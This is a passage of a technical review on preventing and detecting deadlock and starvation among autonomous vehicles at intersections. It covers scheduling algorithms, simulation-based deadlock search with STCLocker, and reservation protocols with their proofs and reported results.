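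4. It updates the times and the slack, then moves on to the next conflict.

The four-car example shows why the check in step 3 matters. Suppose all four cars can enter at time 0. Without conflicts, each would reach its second zone at 1.1 seconds and leave it at 2.1 seconds, with no slack. At SE, letting the northbound car go first would delay the eastbound car by 0 + 1 + 0.2 − 1.1 = 0.1 seconds. Letting the eastbound car go first would delay the northbound car by 1.1 + 1 + 0.2 − 0 = 2.3 seconds, because it would have to wait at its stop line for a car that still has to cross SW. The scheduler therefore puts the northbound car first.

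The scheduler chooses in the same way at SW and then at NW, giving priority to the car whose route starts with that zone. Doing so again at NE would create a cycle, which the check detects, so the scheduler sends the northbound car through NE before the westbound car enters. The northbound, eastbound and southbound cars leave at 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 seconds, and the westbound car enters at 2.3 seconds and leaves at 4.4. No order finishes sooner, since at least one car has to wait outside until another has cleared its first zone. Giving each car the whole intersection in turn would take 9 seconds.

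Sometimes earlier decisions leave a conflict that produces a cycle in either direction. Trying other combinations could take a long time, so Lin and colleagues instead split the cars into two groups by earliest arrival time and let the earlier group go first wherever the groups conflict. All the arrows between the groups then run one way, so they cannot form part of a cycle. The scheduler solves each group separately and splits it again if necessary. It always finds a schedule that works because, in the worst case, every group contains a single car and the cars cross first come, first served.

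The chapter reports simulations of a four-way intersection with one incoming lane on each road and four conflict zones. Cars arrived in each lane at random, averaging one every 10 seconds in the lightest traffic and about one every 1.4 seconds in the heaviest. The researchers compared the scheduler with a first-come, first-served rule and with a method that revised the cars' priorities every second. They also calculated a lower limit on delay by letting cars ignore cross traffic, as if the roads were on different levels.

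In the lightest traffic all the methods matched that limit. Delays under the first-come rule rose rapidly as traffic grew, and the cycle-removal scheduler did better throughout the heavier traffic. In a few of the heaviest cases, where the manager planned 30 seconds ahead, the priority method gave a lower average delay than the scheduler, which the researchers attribute mainly to the priority method's frequent updates. The scheduler also minimises the time at which the last car leaves rather than average delay.

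Another experiment varied the number of zones. In heavy traffic, schedules for four zones were always better than schedules that treated the whole intersection as one zone, and 16 zones usually gave a further improvement. Smaller zones increase the risk of rings, but checking each schedule controls that added risk, at least for vehicles that fit in one zone.

These results concern delay and computing time. The simulated cars followed their instructions, so the experiments could not show how often real traffic would break the schedule. There is also little independent evidence. Shenai and Kabeer got both deadlock checks working in their own program, but their scheduler still had errors when they presented their work. They noted that the paper did not explain one of its steps in detail.

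### When a car falls behind schedule

An intersection manager can send cars a timetable but does not drive them, so they may cross in a different order from the one scheduled. In *Graph-Based Deadlock Analysis and Prevention for Robust Intelligent Intersection Management*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) study the effects of these discrepancies, which they call time violations.

The timetable above can cause a deadlock. Suppose the northbound car enters SE on time but then hesitates there for two seconds. The eastbound car cannot leave SW, and the southbound car cannot leave NW. At 2.3 seconds the westbound car's slot in NE begins. The northbound car should have passed through NE by then, but it is still in SE. If the westbound car follows the scheduled time, it will enter NE, which is empty, and complete the ring. If it follows the scheduled order instead, and waits until the northbound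 car has passed through NE, the cars will only be a couple of seconds late.

Cars that strictly follow the order can still get stuck. If the northbound car breaks down before it reaches the intersection, the westbound car will wait for it even though nothing is in the way. A manager can fix this by changing the order.

Whether changing the order can also end a deadlock depends on where the cars are. In the ring just described, each car is standing in the zone that another needs. The cars have already carried out all four decisions, so the manager can no longer reverse any of the arrows. At least one car has to back out or take a different route.

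Consider the left-turning eastbound car and the northbound car going straight on. Suppose the schedule correctly puts the eastbound car first in both SE and NE, but the eastbound car arrives late and the northbound car enters SE ahead of it. If the manager still requires the eastbound car to go first in NE, neither can move. Because NE is empty, the manager can easily resolve this deadlock by letting the northbound car go first there too. In general, the manager can keep the arrows for what has already happened and look for directions for the rest that leave no cycle. If it finds them, the cars can drive out forwards.

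Schedules can also be made less vulnerable to deadlock in the first place. Lin and colleagues propose an algorithm for this called Robustness-Aware Greedy Scheduling. They compared schedulers and ways of dividing the intersection by how well each avoided deadlock when cars deviated from the schedule. Their algorithm improved this robustness significantly while keeping what they call a good balance with traffic performance. A balance suggests that the robust schedules add some delay, as one would expect if they leave more room for error. A cap on the number of vehicles inside the intersection is simpler to enforce, but it holds cars back even when they are all on time.

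Cars that are on time can also disagree about the crossing order. Lin (2024), in *Cycle-Removal-Based Priority Policies Coordination for Distributed Intelligent Intersection Management*, considers an intersection where vehicles follow different priority rules, for example because manufacturers have different requirements. A mixture of rules can produce a cycle, even though each rule may be free of deadlock when every car uses it. The thesis resolves such cycles by solving a problem similar to finding the smallest set of arrows to remove from a graph so that no cycles remain. Lin adapted two exact methods and two faster approximate ones, and found them effective in numerical experiments. This approach would address the kind of standoff reported between robotaxis from different companies, but only if the companies agreed to share their cars' intended orders and accept the result.

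The simplest safeguard is for every car to use the same rule. In the system that Huang simulated, each car builds the timing conflict graph for itself and deletes every conflict arrow that runs from a later arrival to an earlier one. If two cars have the same arrival time, their identity numbers decide the order. All the remaining arrows between cars run from earlier to later in a single list, so neither graph can contain a cycle. Huang's cars sent each other messages ten times a second, and the system remained robust when up to 55% of the messages were lost. However, every car knew the routes and earliest arrival times of all the others at the start, so there was no risk that the cars would build different lists from different information.

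### Crossing as a job-shop problem

Scheduling theory offers another way to decide whether cars can cross without conflict. In a job-shop problem, each job in a factory has to visit certain machines in a set order, and each machine can handle one job at a time. Ahn and Del Vecchio (2015), in *Semi-autonomous Intersection Collision Avoidance through Job-shop Scheduling*, treat cars as the jobs and conflict zones as the machines.

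One supervisor for cars with human drivers takes over only when the drivers' present actions would make a collision unavoidable. To decide when to do so, it has to check whether everyone can still cross safely.

Each car has a release time and a deadline for each zone, the earliest and latest times it could enter. Its process time is defined here as the earliest time it could leave the zone. These times are fixed in the usual job-shop problem, but for cars they depend on the rest of the schedule. A car that enters SE late will also reach NE late, and one that has to wait for NE may spend longer in SE. A schedule is valid if every car enters each zone between its release time and its deadline, and no car enters a zone before the previous car could have left it.

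Ahn and Del Vecchio prove that a valid schedule exists if and only if the cars can avoid collisions at all future times. Every tenth of a second, the supervisor predicts where the cars will be a tenth of a second later if the drivers continue as they are. If a valid schedule exists from those positions, the supervisor does not intervene and stores a safe plan based on the schedule. If none exists, it applies the plan it stored at the previous step.

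Their supervisor is proven to be "least restrictive" and "non-blocking". Least restrictive means that it overrides drivers only when it has to. Non-blocking means that if it has a safe command at the start, it will always have one, because the unused part of a safe plan is still safe a tenth of a second later. The term does not refer to cars blocking one another. *Safety Verification and Control for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections* (2016) also presents a theorem that the scheduling problem and the collision problem are equivalent.

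Neither property rules out deadlock, and the model in the 2015 paper could not be used to test for it because no car in the model can stop. To make the problem solvable by standard software, Ahn and Del Vecchio let the supervisor set each car's speed directly and require the minimum speed to be greater than zero. They justify this minimum by saying that vehicles do not go in reverse, but ruling out reverse would only require speeds of zero or more.

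The deadlines depend on the minimum speed. In one simulation, speeds ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 and the first zone began at position 10, so a car at position 0 had a release time of 10 ÷ 0.3, or about 33, and a deadline of 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100. As the minimum speed approaches zero, the deadline grows without limit. The guarantee is about collisions. Deadlock cannot occur in the model because every car has to keep moving and so leaves the intersection within a fixed time.

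If cars could stop, the equivalence would also need a new proof, because the existing one assumes that every car reaches every zone on its route. Four cars standing still in a ring never collide, so they would pass the safety test, but they would have no entry times for their next zones. Lin and colleagues let cars stop and wait, which is why their method can deal with deadlock.

### How the cost grows

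Checking one complete schedule takes little computation. If there are *n* cars and *m* zones, each zone has at most *n*(*n* − 1) conflict arrows, so the number of arrows grows no faster than *mn*². The checking time is proportional to the number of nodes and arrows. Doubling the number of cars therefore makes the check take at most about four times as long, and doubling the number of zones at most doubles the time.

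Building a schedule takes longer because the scheduler repeats the check after each decision. Lin and colleagues prove a bound proportional to *E*² log *V*, where *E* is the number of arrows and *V* the number of nodes. For *n* cars and *m* zones, this is at most about *m*²*n*⁴ log(*mn*), so doubling the number of cars could multiply the work by slightly more than 16. Real cases should be easier, since a car crosses only some of the zones. On a notebook computer, the scheduler handled 100 vehicles in about one second, which is fast enough to plan 30 or 60 seconds ahead but too slow for a supervisor that must decide every tenth of a second.

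Finding the best order is much harder. The problem Lin and colleagues set out to solve and the job-shop problem are both NP-hard, so in practice exact methods can take exponentially longer as cases grow. The cycle-removal scheduler avoids this by accepting an order that may not be the best. In *Reinforcement-Learning-Based Job-Shop Scheduling for Intelligent Intersection Management*, Huang, Lin and colleagues combine the graph model with job-shop scheduling and train an intersection manager to find good orders by trial and error.

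Ahn and Del Vecchio need an exact answer, because a supervisor that missed a valid schedule would override drivers unnecessarily. They tested an intersection with 20 lanes and 48 conflict zones, based on the most dangerous crossings in Massachusetts. With two possible orders at each zone, there are at least 2<sup>48</sup> combinations, or about 280 trillion. Commercial software can rule out most of them without trying each one, and it solved the problem within a tenth of a second for up to about 25 cars. Computing time still grew exponentially with the number of cars, and the model did not include rear-end collisions.

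## Searching for deadlocks in simulation

Cars that decide for themselves when to go have no schedule to check for deadlock in advance, because their crossing order depends on how each car's driving software reacts to the other cars. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) argue that it is virtually impossible to verify such software by reasoning from a model of it. The software and its surroundings are too complex, and its learned components are black boxes, so engineers can see their inputs and outputs but not the reasoning in between. Engineers therefore rely on testing, which they do mainly in simulation.

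Deadlocks are hard to find this way, partly because the cars' intentions are hidden. If a car stops at a junction, its recorded position and speed do not show whether it is giving way, obeying a sign or failing to find a route. Deadlocks are also rare among the possible scenarios. With six cars and ten combinations of route and starting time for each, there are a million (10<sup>6</sup>) scenarios. At a little over a minute each, about the time needed in the experiments below, one computer would take more than two years to run them all.

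Many simulation tests cannot produce a deadlock because they place one self-driving car among vehicles that follow a fixed script. A scripted vehicle does not wait for others, so it cannot be part of a ring of vehicles waiting for each other. *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, by Huai, Chen and colleagues, describes DoppelTest, a tool that instead runs a copy of the same driving software in every vehicle. DoppelTest uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising scenarios. It favours scenarios in which cars come close together, make many different decisions, have overlapping routes and commit violations. In 240 hours of testing Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, it found 123 violations that revealed faults in the software.

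DoppelTest checks for collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and cases where the route planner fails to respond, but not for deadlock, so a run in which four cars blocked one another until time ran out would pass. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that found 53 collisions on Apollo, compared with DoppelTest's 30, but it also checks only for collisions and traffic violations.

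### Recognising a deadlock from outside

*STCLocker* describes a tool that searches specifically for deadlocks. It builds a wait-for graph from the cars' positions and speeds alone, and draws an arrow from car *i* to car *j* when two conditions hold:

1. Car *i* has stopped, meaning that its speed has stayed below a small threshold, such as 0.01 metres per second, for five seconds.
2. The path that car *i* seemed to be taking before it stopped conflicts with car *j*'s predicted path. The two paths have to overlap in time as well as space.

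The tool predicts paths with a Kalman filter, a standard method that estimates an object's motion from noisy measurements and projects it forward. It must use car *i*'s motion from before the stop, because a stationary car's recent motion doesn't show where it was going. If the arrows form a cycle, the tool records a deadlock.

Suppose a northbound car is going straight while a southbound car turns left across its path. Each slows for the other, and both stop. Just before they stopped, their predicted paths crossed at the same place at about the same time, so the tool draws an arrow from each car to the other, and the two arrows form a cycle.

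The second condition is only indirect evidence of why a car stopped. If the northbound car stopped because its exit road was full, and the southbound car then stopped for the northbound one, the tool might still draw both arrows, although the northbound car was waiting for the queue, not for the southbound car. *CoSafe* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) uses a very similar test to monitor live traffic, but it exempts cars that have stopped lawfully at a signal. *STCLocker* has no such exemption. It also leaves human-driven vehicles out of the graph, so it would miss a ring that included one.

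### Steering the search towards conflict

The tool starts with a collection of scenarios, picks one, changes it and runs the new version in the simulator. If the cars deadlock, it saves the scenario as one of its results. Otherwise it gives the scenario a score between 0 and 1, where a lower score means the cars competed more closely for the same road space. It keeps the new scenario for further changes only if it scored lower than the scenario it came from.

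Half of the score depends on how often the cars' paths cross:

*φ*<sub>space</sub> = 1 − |*C*| / Σ<sub>*i*</sub>(*N*<sub>*i*</sub> − 1).

Here |*C*| is the number of points where paths in different lanes cross, and *N*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of recorded points on car *i*'s path, so *N*<sub>*i*</sub> − 1 is the number of short segments that join them. Two cars that follow each other along one lane add nothing to |*C*|, because the car in front is unlikely to wait for the one behind. If two cars have 101 recorded points each and their paths cross once, the score is 1 − 1/200 = 0.995. The score stays close to 1 in most realistic cases, but it can still guide the search because the tool keeps a scenario even if its score is only slightly lower.

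The other half depends on timing. For each crossing point *R*, the tool takes every pair of cars that pass through it and finds the smallest value of

*φ*<sub>*R*</sub> = |*t*<sub>*i*</sub> − *t*<sub>*j*</sub>| + *v*<sub>*i*</sub> + *v*<sub>*j*</sub>,

where *t* is a car's arrival time at the point and *v* is its speed there. The time score *φ*<sub>time</sub> is the lowest *φ*<sub>*R*</sub> in the scenario divided by a constant, with a maximum of 1. It rewards cars that arrive together and slowly, as cars do when each is hesitating over the other. In the experiments the overall score was the plain average of the two:

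*φ* = 0.5 *φ*<sub>space</sub> + 0.5 *φ*<sub>time</sub>.

The tool can change a scenario by shifting the cars' starting times. It picks a crossing point and a pair of cars that pass through it, and calculates the gap between their arrivals, Δ = *t*<sub>*i*</sub> − *t*<sub>*j*</sub>. It then moves each car's starting time *a* by half the gap:

*a*<sub>*i*</sub>′ = max(0, *a*<sub>*i*</sub> − Δ/2) and *a*<sub>*j*</sub>′ = max(0, *a*<sub>*j*</sub> + Δ/2).

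For example, a northbound car starts at 4 seconds and reaches the crossing point at 14, while a westbound car starts at 2 seconds and reaches it at 8. They arrive 6 seconds apart, so the northbound car now starts at 4 − 3 = 1 second and the westbound car at 2 + 3 = 5 seconds. If their journeys take as long as before, both arrive at 11 seconds. With both cars travelling at 5 metres per second, *φ*<sub>*R*</sub> falls from 6 + 5 + 5 = 16 to 10.

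The shift can fall short because no car can start before time 0. If the northbound car had started at 1 second and arrived at 11, the gap would have been 3 seconds and its new starting time would have been −0.5 seconds. It would have to start at 0 instead and would arrive at 10 seconds, half a second after the westbound car. The cars may also react to each other on the way and arrive at different times from those the tool calculated, so the tool has to run the scenario to find the actual arrival times.

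The other kind of change alters the routes. The tool adds a car, first removing some if the scenario is already full. To choose the new car's route, it draws random pairs of starting points and destinations, works out a route for each pair with an ordinary path planner, and keeps the route with the lowest space score. Comparing these candidates takes little computation because the tool does not simulate them.

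The tool changes either the routes or the starting times, depending on the scenario's score, *φ*. If no paths cross, shifting the starting times is useless, so the tool changes the routes. Otherwise, it changes the routes with probability *φ* and the starting times with probability 1 − *φ*. For example, a scenario that scores 0.9 gets new routes nine times out of ten.

### What the search found

The researchers tested two driving systems in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Roach makes decisions with a trained neural network, while OpenCDA follows written rules and lets cars exchange messages and cooperate. Each scenario had at most about six self-driving cars, all running the same system, on one of four road layouts: a four-way intersection, a T-junction, a roundabout or a highway merge. The simulator gave the cars perfect information about their surroundings, so sensor errors could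 not cause a deadlock.

For comparison, the researchers also generated scenarios at random and adapted DoppelTest to run in CARLA. They applied the same deadlock test to all three methods, then watched the recordings to decide which flagged scenarios were real deadlocks. Each run lasted two hours, and they repeated every experiment five times. The table gives the average number of deadlocks, summed over the four layouts.

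| Method | Roach, flagged | Roach, confirmed | OpenCDA, flagged | OpenCDA, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 7.6 | 5.4 | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| DoppelTest | 6.2 | 5.0 | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| *STCLocker* | 65.4 | 46.4 | 122.8 | 48.2 |

Steering the search clearly helped with Roach. Each scenario took an average of 71 seconds, so the tool could try about 100 in two hours, or 400 over the four layouts. Roughly one in nine of those produced a confirmed deadlock, compared with about one in 90 of the random scenarios.

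On OpenCDA, the tool flagged more than twice as many scenarios as DoppelTest but found only about 1.65 times as many confirmed deadlocks (48.2 to 29.2). Most of the difference came from the four-way intersection, where it found 14.0 confirmed deadlocks to DoppelTest's 4.2. At the highway merge, the figures were 19.6 and 16.2. The paper's headline claim is that the tool found 3.39 times as many deadlocks as the best alternative, but the ratio to DoppelTest is about 2.8 when only confirmed deadlocks are counted and the two systems are combined.

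The confirmed counts also weaken the researchers' comparison of the two driving systems. Roach and OpenCDA had almost the same number of confirmed deadlocks, 46.4 and 48.2, so most of the difference in flagged deadlocks, 65.4 against 122.8, consists of false alarms. The researchers were surprised by Roach's lower flagged count and took it as a sign that Roach cooperates better. They suggested that OpenCDA's written rules generalise poorly and are sensitive to the order in which the cars make their decisions.

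The random scenarios partly support that reading, since OpenCDA had 21.8 confirmed deadlocks and Roach only 5.4. These figures probably better reflect how often each system gets stuck, because the scenarios were not designed to cause deadlocks. However, more than half of OpenCDA's total came from the highway merge, and Roach did slightly worse at the T-junction, with 2.8 confirmed deadlocks to OpenCDA's 2.4.

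### False alarms and repeated finds

The paper reports that the deadlock test's precision, the share of flagged scenarios that reviewers confirmed, was 68% for Roach and 40% for OpenCDA. These figures appear to be averages over the four layouts, since the totals in the table give 71% and 39%. A simple timer that flagged any car stopped for too long had a precision of only 46% and 20%. Checking the cars' paths is therefore worthwhile, but the scenarios flagged this way on OpenCDA were still mostly false alarms.

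The same test was more reliable on scenarios from the other methods. Reviewers confirmed about 56% of the OpenCDA deadlocks it flagged for DoppelTest and 57% of those in random scenarios. This is probably because *STCLocker* steers the search towards slow cars with crossing paths, the same signs its deadlock test uses. It therefore tends to produce scenes that the test flags as deadlocks, whether or not the cars are waiting for each other. This happened less with Roach, where the precision for random scenarios was also 71%.

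Precision does not measure how many deadlocks the test missed. The reviewers watched only flagged scenarios, so the counts omit any ring that the tool failed to recognise. The researchers also acknowledge that cars might move again after the five-second window, and they excluded apparent false deadlocks when they reviewed the recordings.

A large count can also consist of many versions of one problem. Huai and colleagues sorted their 123 violations into eight types of fault. They also ran a random method in which scripted vehicles surrounded a single self-driving car. It produced 1,109 collisions, far more than DoppelTest did, but every one was the scripted vehicle's fault, and 99% were rear-end collisions into the self-driving car. *STCLocker* counts scenarios rather than causes. Because its search makes small changes to promising scenarios, many of its deadlocks may have the same cause,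 and fixing one rule might remove dozens of them.

In both deadlocks that the paper describes in detail, the cars gave way to each other. In one, a Roach car turning right and another going straight stopped for each other at an intersection. In the other, an OpenCDA car slowed down to join a group of cars on a highway, while the leader of the group slowed down to avoid it. The OpenCDA cars could exchange messages, but communication alone did not prevent the deadlock.

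Communication seems to work better when it leads both cars to agree on which goes first. *LAST-V2X* (2026) reports a simulated crossing in which two connected cars were due to arrive at conflicting times. The later car gave way in all ten runs, and the cars never came closer than 12.7 metres. However, the runs repeated one prepared encounter rather than searching for encounters that go wrong.

### Which parts of the search matter

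The researchers removed parts of the tool one at a time to measure what each contributed. They give only flagged counts for these versions.

| Version | Roach, flagged | OpenCDA, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full tool | 65.4 | 122.8 |
| No shifts in starting times | 37.4 | 99.4 |
| No route changes | 46.4 | 114.6 |
| Space score only | 38.6 | 76.6 |
| Time score only | 35.2 | 97.0 |
| Random choices instead of scores | 18.8 | 55.2 |

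The scores made the biggest difference. Replacing them with random choices cut the count by 71% for Roach and 55% for OpenCDA. Shifting the starting times mattered more than changing the routes, which is plausible because two cars with crossing paths compete only if they arrive at about the same time.

Without confirmed counts, it is unclear whether route changes helped the tool find real deadlocks in OpenCDA. Removing them lowered the total number of flagged scenarios by only 8.2, while the full tool's total included about 75 false alarms. At the four-way intersection, the tool flagged more scenarios without route changes (32.4) than with them (28.4).

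### What a search can and cannot show

A single real deadlock in a simulation shows that a driving system can get stuck, at least under the simulator's conditions. Engineers can replay the scenario, find the rule or decision that caused the deadlock, and run the scenario again after a repair. But as Li and colleagues point out, testing can only detect violations of a property or estimate how likely the property is to hold. It therefore cannot prove that a system has no deadlocks.

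The results for Roach at the roundabout show why it is risky to rely on a search that finds no deadlocks. DoppelTest averaged 0.2 confirmed deadlocks per two-hour run there, or one in five runs, so a single run would probably have found none. The steered search averaged seven in the same time with the same cars and road. A better search might find deadlocks where the steered search found none.

Random testing can put an upper limit on how common deadlocks are. If *n* independent random scenarios produce no deadlock, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so after 500 clean runs it could still be as high as 0.6%. This limit applies to real traffic only if the random scenarios resemble it. A steered search gives no such limit because it deliberately chooses unusual scenarios. The finding that one in nine scenarios trapped the Roach cars is therefore not an estimate of how often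 this would happen in real traffic.

Li and colleagues get more out of each test by calculating the hardest situations that a car could still handle safely, reasoning that a car which passes those will also pass easier ones. Their tests of four open-source driving systems exposed faults that random simulation would have had difficulty finding. To keep the number of tests manageable, they examine one car at a time and assume that the whole system is safe if each car drives safely within the space the traffic rules give it. This assumption may be reasonable for collisions, but it does not work for deadlocks, which appear only when the cars are tested together.

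*STCLocker*'s experiments also leave out several causes of deadlock that matter on real roads. Because the cars had perfect information, none could stop in the wrong place through a positioning error. All the cars in a scenario ran the same software, so the search could not find deadlocks between cars from different companies. The tool kept scripted vehicles and pedestrians away from the areas where the self-driving cars' paths crossed, so that they would not interfere with the conflicts it was designed to create. Roach and OpenCDA are research systems, and the results do not show how often a commercial robotaxi would deadlock.

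Carmakers may not make filling these gaps a priority. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 testing methods to 21 practitioners at a car company. The practitioners considered the deadlock scenarios from *STCLocker* less critical than collisions and not a current priority, although they thought the method might become more relevant where many self-driving vehicles operate together. They were more concerned about how to argue that testing is complete, and the review found only one paper on that question for systems that learn to drive end to end. Any company can reasonably rank collisions first, but deadlocks are a more immediate problem for robotaxi operators than for carmakers, because robotaxi operators run many cars with the same software on the same streets.

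## Reservation controllers

Some intersection managers follow rules simple enough to allow a mathematical proof that cars will never deadlock, which testing cannot provide. Many of these managers use reservations, which grant a car particular conflict zones for particular times. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) sets out the protocol on which many later designs build.

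### The reservation protocol

The protocol works as follows.

1. An approaching car sends the manager its expected arrival time, speed and acceleration, its size, and the lanes by which it will enter and leave.
2. The manager simulates the crossing in short time steps and works out which conflict zones the car would cover at each step.
3. If no earlier reservation covers any of those zones at the same time, the manager grants the request. Otherwise it refuses, and the car can ask again later.
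4. A car with a reservation has to arrive and cross as it said it would. A car without one may not enter.

In *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014), a new request cancels any reservation the car already has. When the manager refuses a request, it updates the maximum distance from which it will accept requests in that lane. This makes it harder for a car further back to book ahead of the refused one.

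Suppose the four cars from the first example reach their stop lines together and send requests in the order shown below. The timings are the same as in the scheduling example, with at least 0.2 seconds between two cars in the same zone.

| Car | First zone | Second zone | Manager's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northbound | SE, 0 to 1.0 s | NE, 1.1 to 2.1 s | Granted |
| Westbound | NE, 0 to 1.0 s | NW, 1.1 to 2.1 s | Refused: too close to the northbound car in NE |
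| Southbound | NW, 0 to 1.0 s | SW, 1.1 to 2.1 s | Granted |
| Eastbound | SW, 0 to 1.0 s | SE, 1.1 to 2.1 s | Refused: too close to the southbound car in SW and the northbound car in SE |

The northbound and southbound cars cross together. The other two wait at their stop lines, request slots again and receive ones starting at 2.3 seconds, so all four cars are through by 4.4 seconds. The cycle-removal scheduler also cleared all four by 4.4 seconds, although it kept only one car waiting outside the intersection.

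The four cars cannot form a ring because none of them holds a zone while waiting for another. The manager admits a car only after checking that each zone on its path will be free when the car gets there, so an admitted car does not have to wait. A refused car waits without holding a zone. Hold and wait can still occur in the queue outside the intersection, where a car with a reservation may be stuck behind a car without one.

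Au and colleagues report that, in simulation, the protocol reduced the delay per car by two orders of magnitude compared with traffic signals and stop signs. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) states that the large reductions occurred in balanced traffic with only autonomous vehicles.

### How first come, first served can starve a side road

Dresner and Stone's manager handles requests in the order they arrive. Zhong and colleagues found that most research on autonomous intersections uses this rule, though some managers favour the longest queue or certain types of vehicle, or auction the slots. The rule needs very little information, but it does not account for how long a car has been waiting.

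In the earlier example of the alley, suppose a car passes along the main road every two seconds and each one reserves its slot eight seconds ahead. The alley car needs the crossing clear for three seconds. When it requests a slot, the next four main-road cars already have reservations, with less than two seconds between them, so the manager refuses. By the next request, another main-road car has reserved a slot, so the alley car's chances do not improve with repeated requests.

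The alley car gets stuck partly because it requests a slot late. If the manager accepted requests more than eight seconds ahead, the car could reserve a slot before any main-road car had claimed it. Otherwise it has to wait for a gap in the traffic, which may never come.

### Processing requests in batches

Au and colleagues' solution, the batch policy, holds requests briefly so that the manager can compare them. Each request can contain several proposals, each with an arrival time, speed, entry lane and exit lane, and the manager can accept at most one proposal per request.

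The manager keeps the proposals in a queue. At regular intervals, it takes those with arrival times in the next few seconds, sorts them by the penalty for making each car wait, and grants reservations in that order. If a proposal comes in too late for the next round, the manager immediately checks whether it fits between existing reservations.

The cost of refusing a car that has waited for a time *wait* is

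*f*(*wait*) = *a* · (*wait*)<sup>*b*</sup>,

where *a* and *b* are positive constants. In the experiments *a* was 1 and *b* was 2, so a car that had waited 10 seconds had a cost of 100 and one that had waited 20 seconds had a cost of 400. The constants do not affect the order within a batch, because a longer wait always costs more. They matter only when the manager compares a cost with a fixed threshold.

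Sorting puts the car that has waited longest at the front of its batch, but that car can still starve if cars from earlier batches have always reserved the zones it needs. Au and colleagues therefore add locking. Once a car's cost passes a threshold, the manager grants no new reservations to cars whose paths cross its path until it has a reservation. The experiments used a threshold of 700, which a car reaches after √700, or about 26.5, seconds.

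Under the batch policy with locking, every car eventually gets a reservation if every car requests again each time it is refused (Theorem 1). Au proves this in an appendix.

1. A waiting car's cost keeps rising, so it eventually passes the threshold and the manager locks the car's request.
2. Each time the manager processes a batch, it grants a reservation to at least one locked car, starting with the highest cost.
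3. Only a finite number of cars have a higher cost than the waiting car, so its turn comes after a finite number of batches.

Cars that arrive later cannot keep entering ahead of a waiting car, because they have waited for less time. Once that car enters, it also leaves, because the protocol does not let any car stay in the intersection forever.

The theorem sets no maximum wait, and it holds only if the waiting car, the cars ahead of it in its lane and the higher-cost cars on other roads all keep sending requests. If a locked car's radio failed, the rule as stated would make every car whose path crosses that car's wait for a request that never came. A practical version would need to release the lock after some time.

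Au and colleagues tested the policy on a main road crossed by a side road, each with three lanes. The main road carried between 72 and 2,200 vehicles per hour in each lane, and the side road carried 360, 540 or 720. They simulated an hour of traffic 100 times for each set of conditions.

The main road benefited most from the batch policy. Only the first car in each lane could request a reservation in these experiments, so under first come, first served a single side-road car could hold up several cars on the main road. With 540 vehicles per hour in each side-road lane and heavy traffic on the main road, the average delay across both roads was about 3.6 times as long under first come, first served as under the batch policy. Side-road delays rose slightly under the batch policy. With 720 vehicles per hour in each side-road lane, delays under the batch policy stayed at or above 10 seconds when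 the main road was busiest.

These experiments show that batching can improve traffic flow, but they did not test the policy on the starved alley it was designed to help. Au and colleagues expect side-road delays to be longer when cars further back can also reserve. An average can also hide one very long wait, so the evidence for liveness comes from the theorem rather than the simulation.

In balanced traffic, the two policies performed almost equally. Batching gave slightly shorter delays at 800 to 1,400 vehicles per hour per lane and slightly longer delays in heavier traffic, perhaps because requests had to wait for the next round.

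### Fitting each new car around the confirmed ones

Lu and Kim's controller, DICA, delays a car instead of refusing it. The head-car rule described earlier comes from their paper, *Autonomous and Connected Intersection Crossing Traffic Management using Discrete-Time Occupancies Trajectory*.

A car's request contains its size and its planned position and direction at each moment of the crossing. The manager converts this plan into timed rectangles, each covering the road the car would occupy at that moment. It uses these rectangles instead of a grid, and fits the new car around the cars it has already confirmed.

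1. It looks for confirmed cars whose rectangles overlap the new car's in both space and time.
2. It takes the earliest conflict and delays the new car's crossing until that conflict disappears.
3. It checks again, because the delay may have created a conflict with another confirmed car, and repeats step 2 if necessary.
4. When no conflicts remain, it confirms the revised plan and sends it to the car.

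For example, suppose a northbound car plans to enter at 10 seconds, but a confirmed westbound car will be in its way. The manager moves the northbound car's entry to 11 seconds. At that time it would meet a confirmed eastbound car, so the manager moves the entry to 13 seconds, when the path is clear. The northbound car can always follow the revised plan because it can slow down or stop at the line.

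Lu and Kim prove by induction that DICA cannot deadlock. At the start there are no confirmed cars, so there is no deadlock. The inductive step assumes that all the confirmed cars can cross when the manager adds a new one. The new car's plan depends only on those cars, and they will all leave, so the manager can find a time for it to cross. The plans of the cars already confirmed do not change, so none of them has to wait for the new car. No car behind the new car in its lane has a confirmed plan, because only head cars may request one. Every car in the larger group can therefore cross.

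In a wait-for graph, every arrow between confirmed cars would run from a later confirmation to an earlier one, so the arrows could not form a cycle. Huang's simulated cars also avoid cycles when they all use one list of arrival times, but here the manager keeps the list.

Starvation is also impossible under the model's assumptions. The manager considers head cars in the order they came within radio range. The number and length of the lanes limit how many cars can be in range, so a car has only a finite number of others ahead of it. DICA needs no lock because the cars in range longest already have priority.

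The original version needed a lot of computation. If each plan has up to *N* rectangles and there are *n* confirmed cars, the manager may have to compare *N*<sup>2</sup> pairs for each car. For each overlapping pair, it searches up to *N* rectangles to find how long the cars occupy the space. One check can therefore take time proportional to *nN*<sup>3</sup>, and the manager may need *n* checks. Since *N* grows at most in proportion to the length *L* of the longest route, the total is *O*(*n*<sup>2</sup>*L*<sup>3</sup>).

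Lu and Kim reduced this to *O*(*n*<sup>2</sup>*L* log *L*). Their version skips cars that cannot conflict with the new one and checks only the stretches where two routes cross. It also estimates occupancy times from speed and acceleration, and uses a faster search to compare plans. Doubling the route length now slightly more than doubles the work, instead of multiplying it by eight. Doubling the number of confirmed cars still quadruples it.

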